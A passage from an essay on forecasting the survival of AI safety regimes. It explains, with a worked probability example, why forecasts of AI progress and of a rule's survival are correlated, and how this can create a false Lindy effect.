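The forecast for a safety regime also depends on the forecast for AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the acceleration since the summer as one reason to slow down. Two months later, Anthropic announced its training delay and the 14-day waiting period. Fast progress can therefore create regimes, and probably also strengthens existing ones when it alarms voters or legislators.

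Fast progress can also end regimes. A company afraid of falling behind has more reason to drop a burdensome promise when rivals improve every few weeks. New capabilities can make the thresholds and tests in a policy outdated, so the policy has to be rewritten. A government may decide that a rule written for last year's models holds back an industry it now considers vital.

This matters to anyone who multiplies the two forecasts together. Suppose fast progress has an even chance of continuing for another year, and a rule has a 40% chance of surviving the year if progress stays fast and an 80% chance if it doesn't. The rule's overall chance of survival is then 60%. Treating the forecasts as independent gives a 20% chance that progress stays fast and the rule disappears, but the true figure is 30%. If fast progress protects the rule instead, and the two survival chances are swapped, the true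 figure is 10%. The few AI regimes so far include examples of both effects, so a forecaster should state which seems stronger and check how much the answer changes if that judgment is wrong.

The link can also create a false Lindy effect. Suppose people adopt most safety rules during periods of alarm and drop many of them when the alarm fades a year later. Young rules will then end more often than old ones, even if surviving the first year does not make a rule more likely to last. A five-year-old rule could also be dropped when alarm fades. The oldest AI regimes on the list date only from 2023, so they cannot yet show which explanation is right.
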